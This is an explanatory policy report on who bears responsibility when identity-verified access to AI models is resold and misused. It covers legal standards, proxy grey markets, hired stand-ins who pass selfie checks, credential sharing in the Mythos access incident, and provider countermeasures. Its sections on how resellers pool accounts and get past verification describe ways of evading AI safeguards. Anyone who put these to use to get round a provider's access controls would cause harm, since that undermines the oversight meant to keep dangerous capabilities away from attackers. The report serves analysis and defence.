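# Who is responsible when verified access to AI is resold and misused

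## Verified access, resale and the meanings of responsibility

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run AI models on their own servers and let customers use them through accounts. These providers increasingly ask some customers to prove who they are, usually with a photo ID and a live photo of their face, before opening an account or unlocking a model's riskier abilities. Verified access means using an AI service through an account whose holder has passed such a check.

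Some people pass an identity check honestly, then sell, rent or lend the account to someone else. Several parties can be involved between the check and any harm that follows. The account holder is the person or organisation whose identity the provider checked. A reseller sells the access on, with the provider's agreement (an authorised reseller) or without it (an unauthorised one), and the buyer uses it. A payment intermediary, meaning a bank, card network, payment processor, wallet or crypto service, moves the money. Banks have long dealt with a similar problem in money mules, people who let criminals use their bank accounts or who move money for them.

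### Why providers check identity

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page for users of its Claude models, says that the company verifies identity to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* is vaguer, mentioning only compliance, security and making sure that users are eligible.

Providers have a legal reason to verify customers, because they can obey a rule about who may use a model only if they know who their customers are. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline after the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using them, and OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called its restriction temporary.

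The analyst firm Forrester expects ID checks to deter some attackers and make it easier to connect activity to a user. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also notes a drawback: customers who dislike the checks may move to a rival that doesn't require them, or run a model on their own machines. That probably explains why providers limit the checks. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesman said the ID requirement in the company's new privacy policy applies to a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The help page describes a broader requirement, under which users may also be asked for ID when they try to use certain capabilities.

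Vetting is strictest for trusted-access programmes, in which a provider gives approved users capabilities or looser safeguards that it withholds from ordinary accounts. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes one for security professionals, including penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses. Their requests can look just like an attacker's, so ordinary safeguards get in their way. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives the principle as "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting". Individual applicants go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which OpenAI gave existing members until October 1, 2026 to obtain. Members may not share or sell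 their access, though its looser safeguards would make an account worth buying.

### What a check establishes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal guidelines on digital identity, distinguishes identity proofing from authentication in its *Digital Identity Model*. Identity proofing happens at enrolment. The service collects evidence such as a passport, confirms that it is genuine, works out which unique person it belongs to, opens an account and attaches one or more "authenticators" to it (a password, a phone, a security key). Authentication happens at each later login, and a successful login demonstrates possession and control of an authenticator. NIST defines the purpose of authentication as showing that the claimant (the person logging in) is the subscriber (the person who enrolled), but this is an inference that holds only while the subscriber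 keeps the authenticator to themselves.

Resale breaks only the link between the person who was verified and the person using the account. The ID is genuine, the face matches and the password is correct. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs and may ask for a live selfie. These checks make forgery harder, but they don't establish who is using the account a week later.

More ambitious designs have the same limit. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes that browsers carry anonymous tokens, derived from the European Union's digital identity wallet, to prove to websites that a human stands behind each visit. Porcelli states that a token shows that somebody with an identity document vouches for the browser, but not that this person is the one reading. Porcelli counts a "renter", who sells the use of their own proofs, among the design's adversaries, and caps how many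 identities one person can present to a site. The cap limits how much a renter can sell but does not stop the renting. Keys ended up rented out to "puppeteers" in Idena, an earlier scheme that tested whether its members were human.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites in Europe, found that 22 of 26 sites let a single verified account stream at the same time from different devices and networks. This shows that verifying an account does not necessarily prevent people from sharing it, but it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI or Anthropic would prevent sharing, because adult sites have less reason than AI providers to police it.

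Stronger login security protects an account well against theft but does much less to stop a willing holder from selling access. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical keys, switches off account recovery by email and text message, shortens sessions and alerts the user to each new login. A seller can still post the physical key to the buyer, and the login alerts go to the seller, who already knows about the sale. Asking for a face or fingerprint at each login would come closer to identifying the user, but a cooperating holder can pass the check and then hand over the open session.

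Verification gives the provider a name to attach to the traffic. *Know-your-customer* (KYC) duties, which governments first imposed on banks, require a firm to identify its customers and monitor how they use the service. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the controls that providers can apply while a model is in use, describes a narrower arrangement in which request logs lead back to a verified account. Qian (2026) points out that if requests come through an API proxy, a server that passes many buyers' requests to the provider through accounts the proxy controls, the provider sees the proxy's address instead of the user's. Logs also expire. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, which may be too short for a victim who takes months to trace an attack.

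### Four kinds of account holder

"The account holder let someone else in" covers very different conduct.

The **knowing seller** passes the check and then sells or rents the account, knowing that a stranger will use it. The seller may not know what the stranger wants it for.

The **recruited holder** is paid to pass a check without understanding what access it gives. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists this as a form of social engineering and gives the example of someone who hands identity evidence to an attacker posing as an employer. According to Qian, recruiters in the AI market look for people in lower-income countries who will complete a check in person. Similarly, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warned in 2021 that scammers were asking victims to open cryptocurrency accounts in their own names for later use in other frauds.

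The **sharer** lends the login to a colleague or friend, usually for free and for a harmless purpose. One example is a consultant on a deadline who lets an unapproved teammate use her trusted-access account. She breaks the same rule as the seller, but she knows the person she is letting in.

The **theft victim** never agreed to share access and is useful mainly as a contrast to other holders. Even a victim may have been careless, though, since NIST expects subscribers to guard their authenticators.

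The FBI's IC3 publication *Money Mules* distinguishes unwitting mules, who believe they are helping a romantic partner or employer; witting mules, who ignore warning signs; and complicit mules, who know their role and may recruit others. It adds that witting mules generally start out unwitting, so a person can move from one category to another. Someone recruited to hold a verified AI account could do the same, taking the first selfie in good faith but ignoring warning signs by the tenth.

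### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, a security tester passes the identity check for a trusted-access programme under her own name and with honest answers. She later sells her login, including anything else the programme requires at sign-in, such as a spare security key, for $300 through an unauthorised reseller. The buyer pays the reseller by card and uses the account in an attack on a hospital that costs it $2 million.

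The tester is a knowing seller. What she knew or guessed about the buyer is left open, and a good deal turns on it.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Asking whether the tester is "responsible" runs together at least four questions.

*Criminal guilt* is between the tester and the state. A prosecutor has to prove a specific offence beyond reasonable doubt, and if the tester is convicted, the result is punishment. A conviction does not by itself repay the hospital, though a court may order restitution.

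*Civil liability* is between the tester and the hospital, which sues to recover its loss and faces a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor would. The same act can lead to both criminal and civil liability. FDIC OIG's *Public Service Alert*, from the inspector general of the US agency that insures bank deposits, warns that money mules risk both prosecution and personal liability for repaying victims. In the hospital case only the buyer carried out the attack, so a claim against anyone else will often rest on secondary liability, which is liability for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. The hospital would also have to show that the access made a difference, since the buyer might have got in without it.

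*Breach of contract* is a claim the provider has against the tester. It is the easiest of the four to establish because she promised not to sell her access and then sold it. OpenAI's terms for trusted access also require the customer to cover what OpenAI owes third parties when someone uses the approved credentials in breach of those terms. The hospital didn't sign these agreements and ordinarily can't sue under them. The provider can collect only what the tester owns, and against a $2 million loss she may well be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court orders.

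A *regulatory duty* is one a firm owes to a public authority, and it can exist before anyone suffers harm. A bank that opens accounts without identifying its customers breaks the rules even if all of them are honest. Often the duty is one of due diligence, which a firm breaches by skipping set precautions, whether or not harm follows. Some laws include a safe harbour, which protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions.

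### From intent to strict liability

Most of these questions depend on a mental standard, the state of mind that a law requires before it holds someone liable. The usual American terms for these states of mind come from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that legal scholars first produced in 1962. Federal law has no uniform definitions, and courts sometimes borrow the Code's. The examples below apply the Code's levels of culpability to the sale of a login.

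| Standard | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent ("purpose" in the Code) | Wants the result | The tester sells to a gang because she wants the hospital's systems to fail |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | The buyer has told her the plan, and she sells because she needs the $300 |
| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | She suspects that the buyer is a criminal and sells anyway |
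| Negligence | Is unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would notice | It never crosses her mind that a stranger might misuse the account |
| Strict liability | Irrelevant | A statute fines any holder whose account a stranger uses, whatever the holder knew |

The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the lower levels of culpability with a glass on the ledge of a rooftop restaurant. Someone bumps it and it falls on a passer-by. The patron who put it there was reckless if they saw the danger, and negligent if they didn't but should have. The act and the injury are the same in both cases. The tester's sale also looks the same from outside in the first four rows of the table, so a prosecutor would have to reconstruct her state of mind from messages, prices and warnings she ignored.

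In the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States*, Justice Elena Kagan described knowledge as choosing a harm with full awareness and recklessness as caring too little about a risk (summarised in American Law Institute, 2021).

Foster (2021) explains in *Mens Rea* (Latin for "guilty mind") that courts must also decide which elements of an offence the required state of mind applies to. When a federal criminal statute doesn't mention a state of mind, courts ordinarily presume that one is required, typically at least knowledge of the facts that separate the crime from innocent conduct. The main exceptions are "public welfare" offences, which often concern dangerous items such as explosives or toxic substances. The tester knew she was selling her login but may not have known about an attack, so it would be far easier to convict her under a law against selling access than under one against helping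 the attack.

Other kinds of responsibility require less. Carelessness can be enough for civil liability if the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, and a breach of contract usually requires no particular state of mind.

### Why each party can point at another

The buyer is the most to blame but may be the hardest to find. The hospital's lawyers can more easily reach the four other parties, each of whom lacked some information that another of them had.

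The tester can say she sold a login and knew nothing about an attack. The reseller chose the buyer, and the provider could have seen every request.

The reseller can reply that it never saw any prompts, that the credentials were genuine, that the tester, not the reseller, had promised not to sell them, and that the provider could have cut off the account at any time.

The provider checked the tester's identity and forbade her to sell her access, so it will blame her for breaking that promise and the reseller for profiting from such breaches. It can add that requests to probe a hospital's network look much like the work the programme exists to support. The hospital's lawyers will answer that the provider chose to loosen the safeguards on that account, and that only the provider could have noticed if the account's use suddenly changed.

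The card company saw a $300 purchase from a merchant that may have described itself as a software shop. It could not read the prompts or the tester's contract, so it can fairly object that it should not be expected to spot a forbidden resale that the provider missed despite having the logs.

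## How verified access is resold

People were reselling access to AI models before providers began checking passports, and many of the accounts investigators have found in this trade do not belong to anyone who passed a check. Anthropic began introducing its ID checks in April 2026. TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026) suggested that older accounts might become valuable, presumably because some would not be checked.

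Many buyers are in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Qian investigated the trade and found professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists using resold access, for as little as 10% of the official price. Some buyers elsewhere want to stay anonymous. *Free tokens for sale*, a 2026 investigation by the login software company Okta, describes sellers who take cryptocurrency and often ask for no personal information.

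Qian divides the trade into three layers. At the top, merchants collect accounts with help from suppliers of foreign phone numbers and payment cards. In the middle, an API proxy operator pools the accounts and forwards buyers' requests through them. At the bottom are the buyers, along with small resellers who buy wholesale and repackage access for individuals. Few participants run more than one or two parts of the trade, and most never deal with each other directly. A merchant may therefore know nothing about how buyers use the accounts, and if a provider shuts down one proxy, the merchants and customers remain.

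### Where the accounts come from

A single pool can contain accounts that their holders sold, accounts opened under made-up identities, and stolen accounts.

Startups are the clearest example of honest holders who sell. AI and cloud companies give young firms free credits to win their business, and some firms sell what they don't use. Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, followed up emails that brokers had sent to founders. One broker offered $100,000 of use a day. Marketplaces listed credits at 30% to 80% off, and individuals advertised smaller lots on public forums, including $10,000 of OpenAI credit. Lenhard roughly estimates that sellers were offering tens of millions of credits, but some of these offers may not have led to sales. Lenhard also listed $200,000 of OpenAI credit on one marketplace, which had not yet approved the listing. Lenhard doesn't say whether any of these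 startups had passed an identity check, though startups have to apply for the credits.

Subscribers can sell a share of a flat-rate plan. Anthropic's Max plan costs $200, and heavy use of it would cost far more at the per-token rates that software developers pay (a token is a short chunk of text). Qian describes resellers who divide one such plan among several users and give each an hourly quota. As a hypothetical example, if a plan allowed use worth $2,000 at developers' rates, a reseller could sell all of it at 15% of that price, take in $300 and keep $100 after paying for the plan. Resellers also buy other people's unused quota and exploit corporate and educational discounts.

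Other accounts have no genuine holder. Okta found a service selling Claude at 5% to 15% of the official price. Its operators said on their website that they collected cloud accounts that came with free promotional credit, and Okta thinks they probably registered these accounts fraudulently. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users. A second service, also with fewer than 1,000 users, attributed its prices to startup credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) also describes an AI video company with a free trial, where Okta logged more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in one month from only 251 internet addresses.

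The rest of the resold access is stolen. Kirk, who works for Okta, describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he had not authorised and an organisation that was billed nearly $1 million. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also handled cases that cost nearly $1 million. In these cases, attackers found accidentally exposed credentials and used them in a proxy within minutes.

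Sources disagree about how much of the supply comes from theft. Unit 42 argues that a proxy operator can't profit by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount, so many turn to stolen credentials. But victims of theft call in Unit 42, so its staff would expect to see stolen keys. Resellers can also get cheap access through the startup credits and shared subscriptions. Qian reports that some merchants buy accounts with stolen payment cards, but says the share is difficult to verify. Press coverage has blurred these distinctions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, a summary of Qian's investigation, has "stolen credentials" in its headline, although Qian describes the theft of cards.

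### Hired identities

When a provider asks for a live face, a merchant can try to fake one or hire a real person. Qian says recruiters travel to Africa and Latin America to find such people, but bases this on informal conversations and desk research. A better-documented precedent is Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Dealers obtained scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

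More detailed accounts appeared in November 2026. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* ("Claude's passport control has spawned a strange business"; Antipov, 2026) relays two of them. The Indonesian outlet Tirto.id described a viral post on RedNote, a Chinese social network. The poster claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to go through identity checks so that he could resell the accounts. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts in the names of Indonesians at 350 to 2,400 yuan, or roughly $50 to $350. The sellers offered no guarantee against Anthropic blocking the accounts later.

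Nobody has independently confirmed that the trip led to a completed deal. The advertisements are somewhat better evidence because they show that sellers thought there was a market, but an advertised price doesn't prove that a sale took place or that a real Indonesian was behind the account. The price also depended on the subscription plan, so it may include the cost of the subscription and is weak evidence of what an identity is worth.

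The story had already reached Indonesian readers through posts on X. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), a blog post about free-share promotions, Claude identity checks and the risks to villagers, discusses two of them. One was about the Claude checks, and the other told an older story about a share-trading app that gave new users free shares worth 100,000 rupiah. People allegedly went to poor villages, signed up the residents, sold the shares and paid the villagers in rice. The blogger found no confirmation from the trading app, Anthropic or law enforcement, and warned that the two posts don't prove that a single operation was behind both schemes.

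Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) ("A shadow business in verifying Claude accounts has appeared in Russia") describes a slightly different service in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude either. Demand grew after Russian users began to face mass checks in October, according to the article. Intermediaries charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to have a citizen of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan or Uzbekistan pass the check in place of the account's owner. They recruit these people on building sites and at other workplaces and pay them a small fee. Life.ru attributes all of this to Baza, a Telegram news channel, and offers no confirmation of its own.

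In the Indonesian version, the merchant creates an account and sells it, while in the Russian version the customer already has an account and the merchant sells a stranger's identity to verify it. Anthropic would then have a construction worker on file as the holder of an account he may never have opened.

These reports come from different regions and describe much the same method, which makes the practice plausible. But none names a recruit or gives the exact amount one was paid. Official figures are unlikely to provide these details. Persona, the company that processes the documents and selfies for Claude, analysed more than 27 million selfies that its clients in various industries had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, according to Antipov. A willing stand-in with a genuine passport would not be among them unless something else gave the person away.

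### Pooling and profit

A buyer pays the proxy's operator and changes a setting so that their software sends its requests to the proxy instead of to Anthropic. The operator forwards the requests through the pooled accounts, spreading the load between them, and replaces accounts as the provider bans them. Unit 42 found that many proxies run on the same few open-source programs, so an operator doesn't need to build much.

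Qian found that one yuan usually buys use that would officially cost a dollar, or about 14 cents on the dollar. A proxy can earn money at such prices in several ways. It profits when its accounts cost less than it charges. It can also cheat by sending requests to a cheaper model and labelling the answers as coming from the expensive one. Researchers at CISPA, a German information-security institute, audited 17 proxies and found that such substitution was widespread. The model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with almost 84% through the official service.

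Buyers may also pay for more tokens than they should need. Providers charge much less for text that an account has recently sent, but a proxy that keeps switching accounts loses the discount. Qian suspects that some operators inflate usage deliberately, though this is hard to distinguish from a side effect of switching accounts.

The last source of income is the buyers' data. Every prompt and answer passes through the operator's server, and records of programmers working with a strong model are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers say that selling these records is the real business and that cheap access is meant to attract buyers. Qian could not verify that operators systematically sell the records, or who would buy them. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate openly. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't show that proxies supplied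 the collections.

Qian thinks that a proxy needs income from data to charge 10% or less. Okta's findings cast some doubt on this, because the service with 881 users attributed its prices of 5% to 15% entirely to free credits. Its operators have good reason not to mention any sale of their customers' data, but they could also charge so little because the access costs them almost nothing.

Nobody has published a proxy's financial records, so it isn't known how the money is divided. The recruit seems to get one small payment, while the merchant can sell the account for several hundred yuan or more and the operator can charge for every request.

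### What the provider can see

The provider learns most about a person at sign-up, when it collects a phone number, a payment card, a billing address and sometimes an ID and a selfie. After a merchant passes the account to a proxy, the provider sees requests under the account holder's name from the proxy's IP address, but it doesn't see the retail sale. The proxy's operator has the buyer's payment, the full text of the conversation, and the buyer's name if the operator asked for it. If the pool draws on cloud credits, the company that made the model may not even have the sign-up record, because the customer opened the account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google.

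Large-scale use can still reveal who a proxy's customers are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

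That comes to an average of only about 700 exchanges per account, which may not look odd for one customer. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts and seeing huge numbers of near-identical prompts, shared payment methods, and traffic that rose and fell together. Information attached to the requests led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, so a proxy doesn't always hide its customer. An attacker who buys one login and uses it for a week would leave much less evidence.

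Anthropic calls the accounts fraudulent and doesn't say how many, if any, were tied to a real person's verified identity. It also published these figures two months before it introduced the passport and selfie check. The figures are good evidence of how large the pools are, but weak evidence about the resale of verified accounts.

Anthropic and Qian also disagree about what the proxies are for. Anthropic describes a network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests "to make detection harder". In April 2026 the White House warned that Chinese entities were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection. Qian thinks both misread an ordinary grey market, in which a handful of AI companies buy alongside far more developers who want cheap access. Mixed traffic would fit either explanation. The difference matters for blame because an operator who built a network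 for distillation knows what the buyer is doing, while one who sells to everybody may not.

### Lending access to a restricted model

None of these investigators describes a trusted-access account for sale. The best-known case of outsiders reaching a restricted model appears to have involved lending. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to about 40 companies in April 2026 because it considered the model too dangerous for general release, given its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

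Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports, based on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen, that a small group of users in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced that plan. Citing Bloomberg, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's online location partly from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

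Reports differ on how willingly the contractor's staff shared access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a worker used their own access to get in and then opened the model to colleagues, which would be lending. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reports that unauthorised users exploited accounts and API keys that contractors shared among themselves, so some people's credentials may have been used without their consent. Nobody reported a payment. The group reportedly wanted only to try out unreleased models and had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

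David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A provider that vets an organisation relies on it to control which staff and contractors can log in, so one careless or generous worker can let a stranger in without any reseller.

### Who has been harmed

The people recruited to pass checks face the most lasting risks. Bhyllabus l'énigme points out that if the recruiter sets up the email address, password and recovery number, a recruited villager can't control or close the account, but its activity still leads back to the villager's name. Qian adds that a merchant can reuse a face and an ID to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes. These are warnings, and neither author describes a recruit who has suffered such harm.

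Buyers' losses are easier to document. Some pay for a strong model and get a weak one, as the CISPA audit showed. Okta contacted a seller who offered a ready-made account with an AI video service for $40 in cryptocurrency and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership after the free trial. The seller had a history of defrauding customers. Even an honest seller can't stop the provider from closing an account, and Life.ru warns that Russians who pay for a stand-in may still lose their accounts. Buyers who send company code through a proxy also give it to an operator they know nothing about. Qian reports warnings that such data could be used for fraud and blackmail, but no confirmed case.

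No public case so far ties a resold account with a verified holder to a specific serious harm to outsiders, such as the attack in the hospital example. The closest cases each lack at least one of these elements. The distillation campaigns reached Claude through resellers, but Anthropic has not shown that real, verified people held the accounts. The million-dollar bills came from theft. The Mythos group had access to a dangerous model, but no one has reported that the group did any damage with it.

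This is weak reassurance, because checks on ordinary Claude accounts began only in April 2026, which leaves little time for an attack to happen and for investigators to trace it. Kirk notes that the true source of a cybercrime is far harder to find when someone commits it through a stolen AI account. Resold accounts pose much the same problem, and an investigator who traces a crime to the verified name may stop there.

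## What providers' contracts and account checks already do

A provider usually can't see the sale of an account, but the seller accepted the provider's terms before getting access, and the provider can keep checking the account afterwards. The terms and the checks both work better against a thief than against an account holder who wants the buyer to get in.

### What customers agree to

Organisations that join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber accept an addendum to their business agreement with OpenAI. The addendum covers "Approved Access Credentials", meaning the organisation's ID, its API keys (the codes software sends to identify the account it is using) and the user IDs OpenAI has approved. The organisation is responsible for all activity through these credentials and may give access only to its own staff who need it. Without OpenAI's written consent, it may not share the credentials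 with outsiders, or share or sell the capabilities they unlock. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it learns of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use.

The customer agrees to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering what OpenAI owes third parties after a breach. The limits on customer liability in OpenAI's ordinary business agreement don't apply to this indemnity. It covers "any use" of the credentials that breaches the addendum, regardless of fault, so on a literal reading a customer whose key was stolen would owe as much as one who sold it. A court might read it more narrowly.

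Individuals apply to the programme separately. OpenAI's help page also bans them from sharing or selling access, so the tester in the hospital case broke the rules whether or not she enrolled as an individual. If she did, whether she owes an uncapped indemnity depends on the terms she accepted.

Ordinary accounts come with many of the same promises. An older version of OpenAI's consumer terms made users responsible for all activity under their accounts and barred them from sharing their credentials. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has similar rules and also bans users from reselling Claude or helping others resell it. Users must cover Anthropic's losses from any breach of the terms, and from "alleged use" of the service, with no stated cap. Anthropic's liability to the user is capped at $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater. Under these terms, a subscriber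 who lends a login to a friend could owe far more than the subscription price.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses and developers, let customers build Claude into their own products but not resell Claude itself without approval, and require them to cooperate when Anthropic asks to verify their identity. The terms generally limit each side's liability to a year's fees, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities, so the uncapped indemnity in OpenAI's addendum is less unusual than it looks. The addendum goes further, however, by lifting the limits on everything the customer might owe under it, which would include OpenAI's own losses.

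Anthropic's commercial indemnity is narrower in two other ways. It covers misuse by the customer or its "Users", and lawyers could argue about whether a stranger who bought a login counts as a User. The customer also doesn't have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of the agreement. Carelessness isn't an exception, so a customer might still have to pay if Anthropic missed obvious warning signs.

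Google's terms look broadly similar. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) requires developers to accept its general API terms as well. A 2021 copy of those general terms banned developers from sublicensing an API to a third party (Google, 2021). In a version of its cloud agreement for US government customers, Google requires the customer to cover claims that arise when the customer or its end users breach the acceptable-use policy. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a third-party summary, Google can suspend a customer who doesn't fix a breach within 24 hours.

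For restricted cyber models, Google and Anthropic rely more on organisations to control who has access. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives approved partners a Gemini model built for finding and fixing software flaws. Google checks each organisation's background and bans it from sharing, redistributing or selling access. Partners can give access only to their internal security teams and must track how employees use the model. The programme had more than 650 partners when it launched in September 2026, according to Flynn (2026) in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

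Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals can join only the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Penetration testing needs Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations and allows up to 75 approved users, all from the team named in the application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The top tier allows 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government review applicants together.

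The tester could have joined Red Team Access only through her employer, which would have had to apply and attest that it ran background checks and required staff to use devices it controlled. She could still have sold her login, but she would also have betrayed her employer, which could have noticed and had its own contract to protect.

A security firm can apply to Anthropic to use Claude on its clients' behalf, but only if its own staff operate the model and the clients see only finished work that staff have reviewed. Firms can also apply to offer some defensive products built on Claude, but not yet ones that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without approval.

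### What an indemnity is worth

A clause that makes the customer "responsible for all activity" governs only what the customer owes the provider. The hospital didn't sign the agreement, so it needs a separate legal ground, such as negligence, to sue the tester.

The reseller didn't agree to indemnify anyone for the tester's account. A proxy operator has probably accepted a provider's terms for accounts it opened itself, but it may have used a false name, and a provider can't easily enforce a promise from someone it can't identify.

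Even between the parties it binds, the indemnity applies only after a third party makes a claim against the provider. Suppose the hospital sues the provider and wins its full $2 million. The provider can then demand the money from the tester, but if she owns only $40,000, it recovers at most 2% and bears the rest. The clause does not increase what the hospital can collect, whether the hospital wins or loses its case.

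An indemnity is worth much more when the customer is a large company, because it can pay and so has a reason to watch who uses its credentials. This partly justifies limiting the riskiest tiers to organisations, although small firms may be unable to pay too. OpenAI exempts government bodies that the law forbids from agreeing to an indemnity, even though some of them could easily pay.

The provider's main sanction is to cut off access, because this needs no court and can be used against people who have no money. OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's trusted access without a refund, or demand more documents before continuing it. Anthropic can suspend a business account if it reasonably believes that the customer broke the ban on resale. Losing access should deter a professional tester who needs the tool for her work more than an indemnity she may never have read, but a villager who was paid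 to pass an account check and never used Claude would lose nothing.

The duty to report misuse helps when a thief has the credentials and the customer wants them back, but a seller won't report her own sale. The contract terms make it harder for her to claim later that she thought selling was allowed, but they don't show that she knew what the buyer had planned.

### Credentials that are hard to copy

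A seller can send a password to a hundred buyers in one message. With a passkey, the user's device instead creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and gives the other to the website. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the secret key, and the website checks the signature. The device never sends the secret key to the website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. Some passkeys are stored in software that can often sync them between devices, while hardware-backed passkeys stay on a physical security key.

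OpenAI first announced that individual members using its most capable and permissive cyber models would need stronger login protection from June 1, 2026. Yubico (2026), which sells hardware security keys, confirmed that the requirement for a hardware-backed passkey took effect on September 1. Biometric Update reports that members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but drop to standard access.

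Hardware keys slow resale and limit its scale. The tester can't sell the same physical key to 50 people, and posting it abroad takes time and leaves a record. But she probably owns more than one. Yubico's bundle for OpenAI users contains two, so she could post one and keep her own access.

She might not need to mail the buyer anything. She could log in, let the buyer control her computer remotely, and touch the security key whenever OpenAI asked for it. OpenAI's shorter sessions would make her do this more often, which would be a real burden on her and leave more evidence that she was helping.

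The stronger login can also hurt a recruited holder. OpenAI's support staff can't recover an account that uses it, so if a merchant keeps the security keys and recovery keys, the person whose face and passport were used to open the account has no ordinary way to get it back.

OpenAI also accepts an organisation's own statement that its staff sign in with phishing-resistant methods, so the safeguard depends on the organisation telling the truth and running its systems well.

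API keys need a different fix because software uses them with no person present. Anthropic currently limits Defense Access to keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not allow API keys in that tier. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement it recommends. The customer's software proves its identity through a system the customer already runs, such as its cloud account, and Anthropic returns a token that expires in minutes.

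A stolen token soon stops working, which would have helped the firms that received enormous bills after attackers found their keys. A dishonest customer can still give a buyer access, because the customer sets the trust rules that Anthropic checks each request against. The customer could tell Anthropic to trust the buyer's server, or forward the buyer's requests through its own server. But a seller who could once just hand over a key now has to keep a service running.

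### Asking for the face again

Providers could also repeat the identity check after an account is open. Anthropic's help page allows for this by mentioning verification requests as part of "routine platform integrity checks", but it gives no schedule.

A repeat identity check should stop most thieves, who don't have the victim's passport or face. It would also be harder for merchants who recruit account holders far away. If the story of the motorcycle trip from Bali to Sumatra is true, the merchant would have to return to the same village for a second selfie or drop the account. The Russian service that reportedly recruits on building sites could pass the check more easily, because the stand-in may still be nearby and willing to do it again for another fee.

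A seller who knowingly resold her account can pass a repeat identity check because she is the person on file. She shows her passport, looks into the camera and returns the account to the buyer. An unannounced check with a ten-minute deadline would be harder for her to arrange around than one with a day's notice, but honest users who were asleep or on a plane would also fail it.

Repeat checks also require the provider or its contractor to keep an earlier image of the user's face, or measurements taken from it, for comparison. Storing less of this data limits what a later check can prove. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic may hold ID scans, photos or video, and "facial geometry".

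### Spotting an account that has changed hands

The provider can also look for a change in how someone uses an account. The user may suddenly log in from a new country, work at different hours, write in another language or send ten times as many requests. But honest people also travel, change jobs and buy laptops, and many use a VPN, which hides their location.

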